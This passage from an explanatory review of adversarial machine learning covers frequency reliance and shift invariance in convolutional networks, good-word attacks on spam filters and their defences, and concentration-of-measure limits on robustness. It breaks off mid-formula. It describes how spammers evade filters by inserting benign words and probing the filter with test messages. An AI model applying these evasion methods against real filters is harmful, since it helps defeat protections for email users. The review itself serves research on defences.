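With 400 questions, these differences are within sampling error. Excluding either low or high frequencies barely reduced the attack's success. Some of this success may be because the model's answers are generally unstable, since Wani and colleagues found that random noise changed about half of them, whatever its frequency. The model also processes images as patches, so the experiment provides little evidence about narrow filters. It does show that a current model can be highly vulnerable at low frequencies.

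Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, asked whether changing the frequencies that a convolutional network relies on makes it more robust. They began with ResNet-18 networks that Shao and others had earlier trained to classify photographs while matching the activity of human visual areas. Networks matched to later stages of visual processing were more robust. They estimated each network's reliance on a frequency band by the share of successful perturbations' power that lay in that band. The bands below are in cycles per image, for images 224 pixels wide.

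| Frequency band | Rank correlation between reliance and robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

People rely on the 28–56 band to recognise objects, so the correlation of 0.98 might suggest that using this band makes a network robust. Shao and colleagues tested this by scrambling the positions of the striped patterns at all frequencies outside a chosen band in 30% or 50% of the training images. Each pattern kept its strength, but only the chosen band kept recognisable structure, so the networks learned to rely on it more.

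Relying more on the 28–56 band made the networks less robust than ordinary ones, despite the near-perfect correlation. Relying more on low frequencies improved robustness only modestly, if at all, even though it shifted the spectrum much more than matching brain activity had. Encouraging the networks to rely on both bands also reduced robustness.

Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequencies is probably a by-product of whatever makes the brain-matched networks robust. Their intervention altered the training images but not the filters, and they acknowledge that a constraint built into the network might work better. Even so, their result makes high-frequency perturbations weaker evidence that high frequencies cause vulnerability.

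### The price of shift invariance

Convolution may also weaken a classifier by making it shift-invariant, meaning that its output stays the same when the image is shifted. A network becomes shift-invariant if it applies the same filters everywhere and then averages their outputs over the whole image (global average pooling). Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, calculate how much robustness a linear classifier loses through shift invariance. They consider circular shifts, in which pixels that leave the image on one side re-enter on the other.

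Shifting an image has the same effect on a linear score as shifting the weights in the opposite direction. If every image must keep its label under every shift, the weights must also stay the same under every shift. Every pixel then has the same weight, so the classifier can use only the total brightness.

Singla and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for any set of training images and all their shifts. A linear classifier can separate two such classes only if their total brightness does, and equal weights then give the largest ℓ2 distance. To see why, take a weight vector of length 1 and average its score over all d shifts of an image. The average is

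(w₁ + … + w_d)(x₁ + … + x_d) / d

The classifier's output depends on the image only through the sum of its pixels. The sum of the weights is at most √d, so the gap between the outputs for two images of different classes is at most 1/√d times the difference between their pixel sums, and equal weights reach this limit.

For example, suppose each image in one class is a white dot on grey (a single pixel of value 1 on a background of zeros), and each image in the other is a black dot on grey (a single pixel of value −1 on the same background).

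- A linear classifier fitted to one white and one black dot in the same place can put all its weight on that pixel. The score is ±1 and the weight vector has length 1, so the distance is 1. The attacker has to erase the dot.
- A shift-invariant linear classifier adds up all the pixels. The score is still ±1, but the weight vector (1, …, 1) has length √d, so the distance is 1/√d. To reach the boundary from a white dot, the attacker subtracts 1/d from every pixel.

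For a 28-by-28 image, the second distance is 1/28, or about 0.036. Each pixel changes by about 0.0013, and the dot remains plainly visible. This perturbation darkens the whole image evenly, so it has the lowest possible frequency. The two weaknesses attributed to convolution can therefore lie at opposite ends of the frequency spectrum.

The two classifiers solve different tasks, however, because the first gives a score of zero to a dot in any other position. Any linear classifier that recognises dots in all d positions needs a positive weight on every pixel, and its smallest weight cannot exceed ‖w‖₂/√d. In at least one position, the dot is therefore at most 1/√d from the decision boundary. A fully connected classifier that learned to recognise the dot in every position would be no safer than the convolutional one. The vulnerability comes from having to recognise the dot anywhere, which a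 shift-invariant network must do even if the training images show it in only one place.

A nonlinear classifier could avoid most of this loss of robustness by comparing the brightest pixel with the darkest and choosing "white" if the brightest is further from zero. This rule is shift-invariant, but an attacker would have to lower the white dot to ½ and another pixel to −½, a distance of about 0.71 whatever the size of the image.

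Convolutional networks do not necessarily learn such a rule. Singla and colleagues analysed a two-layer ReLU network with global average pooling and infinitely many filters, trained on one image and its negative. This network has the same decision boundary as the shift-invariant linear classifier, whereas a fully connected network of infinite width learns the boundary with the largest ℓ2 distance from the two images. Finite networks trained on the two dots matched these predictions almost exactly, with distances of about 1/√d for the convolutional network and 1 for the fully connected one.

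### Convolutional and fully connected networks on the same images

Singla and colleagues next compared networks on real images. They measured shift invariance as consistency, the percentage of cases in which a network gives the same label after a random shift. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images, they compared fully connected networks with single-layer convolutional ones that were shift-invariant by design. For larger images, they used standard architectures.

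| Images | Less shift-invariant networks | More shift-invariant networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected: 16–21% | Convolutional: 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sparse fully connected: 29%; AlexNet: 35% | ResNets: over 75% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet: 78% | Other convolutional networks: over 85% |
| ImageNet | Vision transformers: 78% and 84% | ResNets: 87% and 88% |

In every row, the networks on the left were more robust. The same was true on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos, where ResNets were much more accurate than fully connected networks on unaltered images but less accurate under strong attacks.

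The comparisons on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are the most informative because the networks had similar accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the more robust networks were also less accurate, and a less accurate classifier can be more robust for reasons unrelated to shifts. The larger networks also differ in depth and many other respects. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals during training, was one suspected cause, but Singla and colleagues found that AlexNet was also more robust than VGG networks that didn't use it.

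They isolated shift invariance better in an experiment on MNIST. Each network had 1,000 filters of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the whole image, and the networks differed only in padding, the border around the image over which the filters can slide. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. Consistency under shifts was 18% without padding and rose to 38%, 71% and 98% with padding of 20, 24 and 28 pixels. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust. Narrow filters cannot explain the difference, since every filter was as wide as the image.

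Shift invariance does not always reduce robustness, though. Singla and colleagues created two tasks using signals of 2,000 values. In the first, each class consisted of random vectors perpendicular to one another. The shifted copies of even one of these vectors span all 2,000 dimensions. In the second, the classes were sine and cosine waves, with an odd number of cycles in one class and an even number in the other. Shifting a sine wave produces a mix of sine and cosine waves of the same frequency, so it adds no new dimensions. The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations that fooled each network.

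| Task and network | 50 vectors per class | 100 vectors | 200 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random vectors, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

The fully connected network was about three times as robust as the convolutional network on random vectors, but the convolutional network was two to three times as robust on waves. Every wave sums to zero, so by the theorem no shift-invariant linear classifier could separate the wave classes. The convolutional network must have relied on its nonlinear steps, which makes the linear result a poor guide to how such a network behaves when the classes differ in pattern and not in brightness.

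Singla and colleagues also tested whether the extra directions reduce robustness on their own. They gave all the vectors in a class a shared component of strength p, which guarantees a gap of at least √2·p between the classes however many directions the data fill. They used only fully connected networks because they could not control the gap between all the shifted copies. With p = 0, increasing the number of vectors per class from 50 to 200 reduced the average perturbation from 0.106 to 0.060. With p = 0.3, it fell only from 0.181 to 0.170. They tentatively conclude that shift invariance reduces robustness when the shifted copies bring the two classes closer together.

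## The view that redundant features protect when weight is spread over them

Research on spam filters suggests that redundant features can make a classifier harder to attack, but only if training spreads the weight over them. This differs from the views so far, in which relations among the features mostly make a classifier easier to attack. If an email contains many words typical of spam, a filter that gives weight to all of them can still recognise the email after the spammer removes a few, while a filter that relies on only one or two fails if those are removed.

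### How spammers edit words

Spammers can misspell suspicious words, which researchers call bad-word obfuscation, or add words typical of legitimate mail, which they call good-word insertion. Insertion is usually easier, because the added words can go at the end of the message and don't have to fit its content.

Whether added words get spam past a filter depends on which words are chosen. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports that Lowd and Meek found both random words and common words ineffective against a naive Bayes filter, which weights each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. Most random dictionary words are rare in legitimate mail, so their weights are near zero or even positive. Common words occur in both kinds of mail. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek had more success with words that are common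 in legitimate mail but rare in spam. Without feedback from the filter, adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam through. When the spammer could send test messages, 30 words were enough.

A spammer can largely make up for not knowing a filter's weights by sending test messages. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes a procedure that starts from a legitimate message and lists every word in which it differs from the spam. The spammer then shortens this list of changes by undoing an unnecessary change or replacing two changes with a single new one, checking each time that the filter still accepts the message. When neither step works any longer, the list is less than twice as long as the shortest one that would succeed. If it were twice as long, each change on the shortest list would either be on the spammer's list too or have less effect than two of the spammer's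 changes together, so the shortest list would lower the score too little to succeed.

Lowd and Meek tried the procedure on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with more than 250,000 features. The spammer needed a reasonable number of test messages to get past the filters with close to the minimum number of changes, even when using a vocabulary of only 1,000 words. Keeping the weights secret is therefore a weak defence. The minimum number of changes matters more, and it depends on how training distributes the weight.

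### Ten words that always occur together

Suppose ten words always occur together in spam and contribute a total of 3 to the score. The training data then determine only the sum of their weights. One word can have a weight of 3, or each can have a weight of 0.3, and every unaltered email gets the same score either way.

| | One word carries 3 | Each word carries 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the clean score | 3 | 3 |
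| Deletions that remove it | 1 | 10 |
| Euclidean length of the weights | 3 | 0.95 |
| ℓ2 change that removes it | 1 | 3.16 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 3 | 3 |
| ℓ∞ change that removes it | 1 | 1 |

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes assume that the features can take intermediate values, as pixels can. Spreading the weight helps against edits and ℓ2 changes but makes no difference against ℓ∞ changes. In the earlier example with four features, spreading the weight made the ℓ∞ attack more effective because that example held the Euclidean length of the weights fixed, whereas this one holds the clean score fixed.

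Regularisation decides which of the two filters training produces. With ten identical features, an ℓ2 penalty is lowest when the weights are equal. An ℓ1 penalty, which designers use to give most words a weight of zero, is 3 for both filters, so a slight difference between the words can decide which one training produces. Suppose that one word appears in every spam email of this kind, while each of the other nine is missing from a few, and no email lacks more than one word. If the words must contribute at least 3 to the score of every such email, the ℓ1 penalty is lowest when the reliable word has a weight of 3 and the others have zero. The ℓ2 penalty is lowest when the reliable word has a weight of 0.37 and the others have 0.33 each.

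But an ℓ2 penalty does not always spread the weight. Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, point out that it still gives more weight to the features that contribute most. They created 1,000 examples with 20 features, reversed about a fifth of the labels at random, and added two more features that each equalled the label. They then trained a support vector machine with an ℓ2 penalty on half the examples. When they deleted one of the two perfect features from the test examples, the error rate remained zero. When they deleted both, it rose to 47.7%, close to guessing, although a classifier using the other 20 features could have achieved about 20%.

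Each of the two perfect features could compensate for changes to the other because both had a lot of weight. The 20 weaker features also carried information about the class, but they had too little weight to protect the classifier.

### Training against the worst deletions

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, proposed training the filter to withstand deletions. During training, an imaginary adversary can set K features of each example to zero. Feature j contributes y·wⱼxⱼ to the score on the correct side, so the adversary deletes the K features with the largest contributions. If sᵢ is the sum of these contributions in example i, training minimises

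½‖w‖₂² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ + sᵢ)

where C sets the balance between the size of the weights and the errors. Without sᵢ, this is the ordinary support vector machine. The method amounts to adversarial training with an ℓ0 budget of K, limited to deletions.

Suppose a spam email contains only the ten words above and K = 1. If one word carries all the weight, deleting it reduces the score to 0 and the loss is 1. If each word has a weight of 0.3, the score after one deletion is still 2.7 and the loss is zero. The adversary also deletes good words from the legitimate training emails, so this training discourages heavy reliance on any single good word, even though it does not simulate insertions.

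The difficulty is that the adversary's choice of features changes with the weights. Globerson and Roweis get round this by writing sᵢ as the smallest possible value of

Kz + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_d

where z + vⱼ must be at least as large as the contribution of feature j, and no vⱼ may be negative. Here z acts as a threshold, and vⱼ is the amount by which feature j exceeds it. For example, if the contributions are 3, 2, 1 and 1 and K = 2, then z = 2 gives 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is the sum of the two largest. Training can now minimise over the weights, z and the vⱼ together, which makes it a quadratic program that standard software can solve. The number of variables grows with the number of examples times the number of features, so in 2006 the method was practical for about a thousand of each.

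Globerson and Roweis tested their method on two collections of email, one with 57 features and one with 185, and trained on only 50 emails at a time. On the first collection, their filter made fewer errors than a support vector machine even when they deleted no features. They suggest that the support vector machine overfitted or that the emails had changed over time. On the second, their filter was better with up to 20 features deleted per email. Beyond that, both filters did no better than always choosing the more common class. Their method also lost less accuracy than a support vector machine when they deleted pixels from handwritten digits.

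These tests are weak evidence about attackers because the deletions were random. Globerson and Roweis also chose K using separate emails with the same number of deletions as the test emails, which a real filter's designer would not know in advance.

### Capping, averaging and reweighting

Dekel and Shamir replaced the ℓ2 penalty with a cap on the largest weight. If no weight exceeds C in absolute value, changing one word moves the score by at most C. An attacker therefore needs at least

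|f(x)| / C

edits, whether they are deletions or insertions. With a score of 3 and a cap of 0.3, that is ten edits. The cap only helps if there is enough redundancy, since a spam email cannot reach a high score under a low cap unless it contains many useful words.

Their method also lets the designer assign a value to each feature. The imaginary adversary can delete any set of features whose total value is within a limit, and the score must be higher when more valuable features remain. In the experiment with two perfect features, Dekel and Shamir gave each of these a value of 10 and each of the other 20 a value of 1, and set the limit at 20. With both perfect features deleted, their method had an error rate of 22%, compared with 47.7% for the support vector machine. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because it used prior information about which features were valuable.

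They also ran a test closer to a real attack, in which an adversary deleted the most valuable features of each test email first. Their filters again made fewer errors than a support vector machine. One filter was a modified perceptron, a simple algorithm that adjusts the weights after each example. The modified version also cut back any weight that exceeded the cap.

Redundancy helps even more when the attacker chooses which features to corrupt but not their new values. Suppose that half of the features take random values and that every contribution to the score has a size of about 1. With 100 features, the 50 intact ones contribute 50, while the random ones mostly cancel and contribute about 7. With 10,000 features, the intact ones contribute 5,000 and the random ones about 71. An attacker who could also choose the values would avoid this cancellation.

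Capping each weight is a suitable defence against an attacker who changes a few words, whereas limiting the sum of the absolute weights is suitable against an ℓ∞ attacker. *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* also concludes that the best regularisation for a linear classifier depends on the kind of attack.

In *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, Kolcz and Teo (2009) tried to even out the weights through averaging and reweighting. Averaging combines several filters, each trained on a different part of the dictionary. If ten filters are each trained on a different one of the ten words, each puts a weight of 3 on its word, and the average filter gives every word a weight of 0.3. Reweighting scales down the features that a first filter relied on most, then trains a second filter. A scaled-down feature needs a larger weight to have the same effect on the score,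 so the penalty on large weights tends to shift the second filter's weight toward other features.

### Even weights do not guarantee protection

Researchers have also used the evenness of the weights as a measure of security. Let Sₖ be the share of the total absolute weight that the k heaviest features carry. As Zhang and colleagues explain, weight evenness is

E = 2/(d − 1) · [d − (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_d)]

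If one feature carries all the weight, every Sₖ is 1 and E is 0. If all the weights have the same size, Sₖ is k/d and E is 1.

Zhang and colleagues compared this measure with the hardness of evasion, the average minimum number of words a spammer must change. They trained 200 linear filters on different samples of 200 emails and found almost no correlation between the two. They suggest this is because evenness depends only on the weights, not on the data. For example, suppose ten synonyms each have a weight of 3, but every spam email contains only one of them. The weights are perfectly even, but deleting that one word removes the synonyms' whole contribution, because redundant words protect a filter only if they occur in the same email.

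The result does not rule out a benefit from spreading weight. If all 200 filters came from the same training method, they may have differed too little in how evenly they spread weight to reveal an effect.

Results from malware detection are also discouraging. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) report in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* that Grosse and colleagues restricted a malware detector to features of nearly equal importance and found that this did not work as a defence. They also cite an Android malware detector that Demontis, Melis and colleagues designed to have more even weights. It detected 95% of ordinary malware, but only 60% when an attacker who knew the weights could add features.

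### Why a smaller dictionary can help the spammer

Designers often reduce the dictionary to save computation and avoid overfitting. If ten words always occur together, ordinary feature selection may keep only one, because the other nine do not improve accuracy. The spammer then has to delete only that word.

Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed adversarial feature selection, which chooses the set of words that maximises

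accuracy + λ × hardness of evasion

where λ sets the importance of security. Their algorithm adds one word at a time, and simulates attacks on the filter for every candidate word. They compared it with ordinary selection using dictionaries of 100 to 400 words and a false alarm rate of 1%. Under attack, their filters always caught significantly more spam, and without an attack they were about equally accurate.

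Selecting words in this way made attacks harder but did not prevent them. In one test, the attacker knew which words the filter used but not their weights, and trained a substitute filter on 500 emails. By changing up to 20 words, the attacker evaded the real filter almost every time.

Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, measured how an attack changes the number of words a classifier needs to reach its lowest error rate. They trained four kinds of classifier on Enron emails, using between 5 and 1,000 words as features. Without an attack, the error rate typically stopped falling at a certain number of words. With an attack, reaching the lowest error rate tended to require more words, even though using more words increases the risk of overfitting.

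Li and Vorobeychik also describe feature cross-substitution, an attack that a small dictionary makes easier. The spammer replaces a word with an equivalent one that the filter ignores. If the filter uses "money" but has dropped "cash", swapping one for the other removes the weight without changing the meaning. A misspelling such as "claerance" has the same effect. A cost function that counts edits treats such a swap as two changes, since one feature goes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. Li and Vorobeychik group the words into equivalence classes and assign zero cost to a swap within a class. This greatly reduced the cost of the attacks, and the reduction was greater for larger classes.

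Redundancy therefore helps the spammer when the words are substitutes and the filter has dropped some of them, but helps the filter when the words occur together and all have weight.

Li and Vorobeychik tested one remedy in which the filter has a single feature for each equivalence class, equal to 1 if any word in the class is present. Swapping words within the class then has no effect. If the ten words in the earlier example formed one class, the spammer would have to delete all ten, as with evenly spread weights, but their contribution would stay at 3 until the last deletion. On the Enron emails, this filter often made fewer errors under attack than two earlier methods based on game theory, but it did relatively poorly on a second collection, Ling-spam. The designer must also know in advance which words a spammer might use as substitutes.

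The second remedy treats training as a game in which the designer chooses the weights first and simulated spammers respond. The algorithm adds the spammers' best attacks to the training problem, computes new weights, and repeats until it finds no new attacks. It keeps the ℓ1 penalty, so it uses extra words only when they reduce the training loss by more than they increase the penalty. When the simulated spammers could send more test messages, the filter used more words. This supports the claim that redundancy is more valuable against a stronger attacker.

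The game-based filter had the lowest error rates on both email collections and on a set of web advertisements. But the attackers in the test followed the same model as those in training, which gave the filter an advantage. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, let both players choose at random from a range of strategies, so the attacker cannot know the exact weights. They report a better balance between detection and false alarms than earlier secure classifiers, even against attacks that differed from those assumed in training.

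### Filters without good words

Fleshman and colleagues trained spam filters on two public email collections, from 2006 and 2007, using logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty and the 10,000 most common words in each collection as features. The attacker knew the weights and appended the words with the most negative weights to spam emails. Seven words were enough to get every spam email past the 2006 filter, and four were enough for the 2007 filter. This would be expected if the ℓ1 penalty had concentrated the negative weight on a few words, but they did not test a filter with evenly spread weights for comparison.

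Their defence was to forbid negative weights. The constant b is then negative, and the filter labels an email as spam only if the weights of its words add up to at least |b|. Inserting words can raise the score but never lower it, so good-word insertion fails. The table shows how the filters performed without an attack. Precision is the share of emails labelled as spam that are spam.

| Emails | Weights | Accuracy | Spam detected | Precision |
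|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Unrestricted | 96.5% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| 2006 | Non-negative | 82.6% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| 2007 | Unrestricted | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2007 | Non-negative | 93.6% | 94.0% | 96.2% |

The error rate rose about fivefold on the 2006 emails and about twentyfold on the 2007 emails. About two-thirds of the emails in each collection are spam, so a filter that labelled everything as spam would be about 66% accurate. The fall in precision also hurts users, because a larger share of the blocked emails are legitimate.

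Fleshman and colleagues argue that the loss is acceptable when the alternative is a filter that fails completely under attack. They compare their result with the defence in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008). That defence detected 74.3% of the spam at 77.2% precision under a weaker good-word attack on the 2006 emails.

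The same approach worked against added features in malware detection. A linear detector used short sequences of bytes as features, and about 67,000 of its million weights were non-zero. Appending the 41 most harmless-looking sequences let every malicious file evade detection. With non-negative weights, no added sequence could help the attacker, but accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.1%.

Fleshman and colleagues see these results as a counterexample to the claim by Demontis, Melis and colleagues that a secure classifier must give up some sparsity. The non-negative filters give every good word a weight of zero and are still immune to insertions, so spreading the weight is unnecessary if the attacker can only add words. But if a single spam word carried most of the weight, a spammer who can also delete or misspell words could defeat a non-negative filter with one edit.

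## Whether more pixels mean more vulnerability when neighbours are correlated

Neighbouring pixels are redundant features, like spam words that always occur together. Raising an image's resolution adds more redundant features, because each new pixel nearly repeats the pixels around it. Changing the resolution therefore tests whether having more inputs makes a classifier more vulnerable even when the inputs are strongly correlated.

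### Copying every pixel

In the extreme case of correlation, each pixel becomes a k-by-k block of identical copies, as in the earlier example of enlarged photographs. A linear classifier that gives each copy 1/k² of the original weight keeps the same scores and the same ‖w‖₁, so the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary doesn't change. The squared weights for pixel i sum to k² × (wᵢ/k²)² = wᵢ²/k², so ‖w‖₂ shrinks by a factor of k and the ℓ2 distance grows by the same factor. Because the image also has k² times as many pixels, a perturbation k times as long has the same root-mean-square change per pixel.

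An attacker who can change each pixel by a given amount gains nothing from the copies. But training may divide the weight unequally among them. The table enlarges the earlier four-pixel example, which had weights (4, 2, −2, 1) and a score of 3, using k = 2. All four classifiers give the unaltered image the same score.

| Classifier | ℓ2 distance | Change per pixel | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
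| Original image | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Enlarged, weight shared equally | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Enlarged, all weight on one copy of each pixel | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Enlarged, equal shares, then +10 and −10 on two copies of the first pixel | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The last classifier puts a large weight on the difference between two copies, and this difference is zero in every natural image. This is boundary tilting along a direction in which the data do not vary, and enlarging an image creates many such directions.

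Independent new pixels would behave differently, because their contributions to the score partly cancel. Suppose every pixel varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the class means are close together and the boundary passes between them. The scores then have a standard deviation of about ‖w‖₂, so a typical input is at an ℓ2 distance of about 1 from the boundary, regardless of the number of pixels. With k² times as many pixels, the change per pixel needed to reach the boundary shrinks by a factor of k.

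### Concentration of measure

Some theorists argue that with enough input features, every classifier must be vulnerable. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all of the probability lies close to any region that contains half of it.

Suppose an image has n independent values, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Half of all such images have an average brightness below 0.5. The ℓ2 distance from a random image to the plane that separates the two halves is typically about 0.29, whatever n is, while the distance between an all-black and an all-white image is √n, or about 55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

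Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turn this property into a bound for any classifier. They assume that the images in a class have a probability density that never exceeds some number U, where U = 1 means that the class is spread evenly over all possible images. They also assume that the classifier assigns the class to at most half of all possible images. A random image from the class is then either already misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of an adversarial example, with a probability of at least

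1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

The paper's statement of the theorem has 2π in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the proof. The proof has three steps:

1. The images that the classifier assigns to other classes fill at least half of the space.
2. By an isoperimetric inequality, which limits how slowly a region can grow when we extend it in all directions, the images more than ε away from that half have a total volume of at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε).
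3. The probability that an image from the class falls in this safe region is at most the region's volume times the highest density, U.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, at least 99.3% of images are misclassified or vulnerable. A perturbation of ℓ2 norm 1 spread evenly over 3,072 values changes each by 0.018. Over the 480,000 values of a 400-by-400 colour image, it changes each by only 0.0014. The same formula holds for an ℓ∞ budget, but the bound is much weaker. With ε = 0.03 the bound is negative, so it gives no guarantee.

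### How correlation changes the limit

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, prove a version for normally distributed data with any covariance. Let p be the classifier's error rate and λ₁ the variance along the first principal component. The share of inputs that lie within an ℓ2 distance ε of an error is at least

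Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/√λ₁)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If p is 1%, half of all inputs lie within 2.33√λ₁ of an error.

Suppose there are 10,000 pixels, each with a standard deviation of 1. If they are independent, λ₁ = 1 and the distance is 2.33, or 0.023 per pixel. If they are almost perfectly correlated, λ₁ is close to 10,000 and the distance is about 233, or 2.33 per pixel, which is more than twice each pixel's standard deviation. Correlation therefore raises the limit on how robust a classifier can be, though a trained classifier may not come near that limit.

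### Enlarged digits

Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of dimension by copying each pixel of the MNIST digits into a k-by-k block. They proved that this changes the limit on robustness only by a factor of k, for nonlinear classifiers as well as linear ones. Any classifier for the large digits can also classify small ones if we enlarge them first, which makes a perturbation k times as long. A classifier for small digits can likewise classify large ones if we first average each block, which shortens a perturbation by a factor of at least k. Every classifier for small digits is therefore vulnerable to a perturbation of length ε if and only if every classifier for large digits is vulnerable to one of length kε.

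After ordinary training, however, networks for larger digits were much easier to fool, even with ℓ2 perturbations of the same length. After adversarial training, the perturbations that fooled the networks doubled in length when the images grew from 28 to 56 pixels per side, and doubled again at 112, as the theorem predicts for the best classifiers. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that ordinary training caused the extra vulnerability. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found the same pattern in CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged by copying pixels.

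Shafahi and colleagues suspect that their adversarially trained networks were near the limit. The doubling is weak evidence for this, because even a poor classifier would show it if it first averaged each block.

They also compared 56-by-56 digits, which have 3,136 input values, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photograph classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the photographs varying in more complex ways and having less correlated neighbouring pixels, which makes U smaller. The comparison shows that the number of inputs does not determine vulnerability. It does not isolate the effect of correlation, because the two tasks differ in many other ways.

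### Localized classes

The bound in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* becomes useless when neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, because U, the maximum density of the image distribution, becomes enormous. Suppose the 3,072 values of an image form 1,536 independent pairs, and the two values in a pair never differ by more than 0.01. Each pair can then take only about a fiftieth of its possible combinations of values, so its density is about 50 and the density of the whole image is about 50¹⁵³⁶. The bound gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 44, although a perturbation of at most 28 is enough to turn any image completely grey.

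Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, show that robust classification requires classes to be confined in this way. They call such classes "concentrated", but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the word "localized" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure. A class is localized at rate a if nearly all of its images lie in a set with a volume of at most

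C e^(−an)

where C is a constant. Pal and colleagues scale the inputs to a length of at most 1. They prove that if a classifier withstands ℓ2 perturbations of size ε on nearly all inputs, at least one class must be localized at rate ε.

An input withstands the attack only if it lies at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is near its surface. For example, reducing the radius of a 784-dimensional ball from 1 to 0.9 leaves about 10⁻³⁶ of its volume.

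Localization alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that inputs of one class rarely fall within 2ε of the sets that hold the other classes. When both conditions hold, a robust classifier exists, but the proof gives no general method for training one.

They illustrate this with inputs on the surface of a sphere. One class lies in a small cap and becomes denser towards its centre, while the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class has no upper limit, so the corresponding bound for a sphere gives no guarantee. A linear classifier that separates the cap from the rest of the sphere is robust. If the cap has a radius of 0.1, a perturbation of 0.01 can push only about a tenth of the cap's inputs across the boundary, whatever the number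 of dimensions.

Measurements on real images also suggest that concentration of measure does not rule out robust classifiers. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) concluded that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. Prescott and colleagues later estimated that concentration would allow an imperfect CIFAR-10 classifier to withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 on more than 93% of images. Their method uses the distribution of the images but not their labels, so it does not show that training can produce such a classifier.

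### The same images at four resolutions

Copied pixels contain no new detail. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues published a study that started from high-resolution images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so that the subject stayed the same but the larger versions had more detail. They used three collections:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
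- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of dishes in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 images made by ten image generators, and the task is to identify the generator.

They trained four kinds of network separately at each resolution. Three were convolutional (MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small and ResNet-50), and the fourth was a small trainable classifier on top of a fixed CLIP vision transformer. Each kind had four versions: undefended, adversarially trained, with JPEG compression of the inputs, and with a denoiser. The total was 192 trained networks.

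To compare resolutions, they divided the squared ℓ2 length of each perturbation by the number of values in the image. This gives the mean squared error (MSE), which would stay the same at every resolution in the pure copying case. For each correctly classified image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled the network, and they recorded the MSE that was enough to fool it on 90% of these images. The table gives this MSE in millionths, for image values between 0 and 1, for the most robust of the 16 networks at each resolution.

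| Images | 64 pixels | 128 | 256 | 400 | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 | 15-fold |
| Food-30 | 315 | 149 | 87 | 57 | 6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 22-fold |

Attacks became easier with every increase in resolution. For Food-30, the root-mean-square change needed fell from about 4.5 to 1.9 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class needed larger changes, but these also shrank as resolution rose.

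The effect lies between the two simple cases. Going from 64 to 400 pixels per side multiplies the number of values by 39. If the new pixels were copies and the classifier shared the weight equally, the MSE would not change. If they were independent and the total length of the perturbation stayed the same, the MSE would fall 39-fold. The √d rule for networks with random weights also predicts a 39-fold fall, so the trained networks lost less robustness than it implies.

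Adversarial training made the networks much more robust, but they still became easier to fool as resolution rose. This held for ResNet-50 on Food-30, even though adversarial training raised the MSE by a factor of 23 at 64 pixels and 33 at 400.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also measured localization. For each class, they drew the smallest box around all its images, with sides along the principal components, and calculated

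λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n

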